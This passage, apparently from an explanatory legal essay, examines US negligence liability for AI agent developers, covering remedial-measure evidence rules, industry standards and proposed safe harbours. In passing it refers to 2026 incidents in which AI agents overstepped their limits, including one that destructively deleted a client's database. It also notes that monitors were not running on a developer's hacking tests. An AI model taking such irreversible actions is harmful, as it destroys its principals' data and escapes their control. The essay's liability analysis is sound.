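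Courts disagree most about whether to admit investigation reports. In *Limiting Limited Liability*, McQuillan (2023) complains that judges reach different results because the federal rule never defines the measures it covers. In *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu* (2019), which arose from a death in the line of duty, a federal court in Hawaii admitted the official investigation report but not its recommendations. A court that took the same approach to OpenAI's August report would let jurors read about the May warnings and the monitors that weren't running, but would remove the section on improvements. Massachusetts is stricter, since its courts have also excluded the results of a defendant's own investigation, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts.

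In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. In California's state courts, a plaintiff could therefore use a later confirmation step to help prove that the earlier agent was defective. The rule also governs only what a court may hear, so it doesn't stop the FTC from demanding documents about a fix during an investigation.

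### Do industry standards settle what care requires?

Following a standard is evidence of care, but a court can still decide that the whole industry was careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted, because the tugs had no working receivers. Few tug owners supplied them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible because receivers were cheap and an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

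AI agents are newer than radios were then, and developers have less custom to follow. The best-known American framework is a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, published in 2024 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It predates the agents that caused the damage in 2026. A developer that followed it could show a serious process for finding and managing risks, but a plaintiff would ask whether that process led to a confirmation step.

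A company's own practice can hurt its defense more than the industry's practice. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents, so it would have to explain why its hacking tests, which were riskier, got less attention. It would have to explain this even if no other laboratory had monitored such tests and it could call monitoring unusual.

### Does any law protect a developer that follows a standard?

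No American statute appears to give the developer of an AI agent a general safe harbour, meaning protection from victims' damages claims in return for following a standard. The closest is the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, under which courts presume that a defendant used reasonable care. A defendant also isn't liable if it discovers its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI guide or another recognised framework.

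This protection applies only when the state's attorney general sues for penalties under the same chapter. The chapter bans conduct such as intentional discrimination and encouraging self-harm, but none of its bans covers a mistaken deletion. The chapter gives victims no right to sue, and nothing in it requires a court to dismiss an ordinary negligence claim.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have let companies that use AI for important decisions about people show reasonable care by running a risk programme consistent with NIST's framework, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. The legislature replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the new version drops both the duty of care and the affirmative defences. From 2027 it will instead divide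 fault between developers and deployers, limit developers' liability to uses they intended, advertised or agreed to, and cancel contract terms that make one party indemnify another for violations. The new law covers decisions such as hiring and lending, so it won't apply when an agent deletes a database, but legislators could copy the way it divides fault.

Some states have safe harbours for data breaches. Ohio gives a company a defence to some negligence claims if its security programme follows a recognised framework. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2610* protects smaller businesses with such a programme only from punitive damages. Neither law would help the cloud-bill firm much, because both concern outsiders obtaining personal information, and the agent only destroyed it.

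Several bills would go further:

- In California, SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that it stalled in 2025 and that its backers planned a new version with a different form of legal protection.
- In Illinois, SB 3444 would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026).
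- In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed immunity for developers that publish a model card and key design specifications, but only where licensed professionals use the product, according to PYMNTS.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane later said that the company's blanket support was an oversight and that it had never backed the bill's liability shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Oddly, the shield would protect a careless developer only if the harm reached 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, so it wouldn't have covered any of the 2026 incidents.

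The best argument for a safe harbour is that it would protect developers that test for overreach, record what they find and publish the results. At present, a developer that does these things is also creating evidence against itself. A safe harbour would also help small developers, which can't afford to learn from a lawsuit what a jury considers reasonable, and it would give everyone a reason to adopt good practices before an accident.

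One objection to giving certified developers full immunity is that victims could be left with the losses. In the cloud-bill example, the client might have to bear the $60,000 loss even if it could prove that the developer had carelessly left out a confirmation step. Standards also age quickly, as the 2024 NIST guide shows, and a company that is safe from lawsuits has little reason to do more than the standard requires. Private certifiers would compete for developers' business and could be tempted to be lenient. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) rejects the premise, arguing that the public can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care.

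Full immunity seems too generous while the standards are this immature. A better rule would copy Texas's data breach law and shield a developer that follows a current standard from punitive damages only. The developer could then keep honest records at less risk, and the client could still recover its $60,000.
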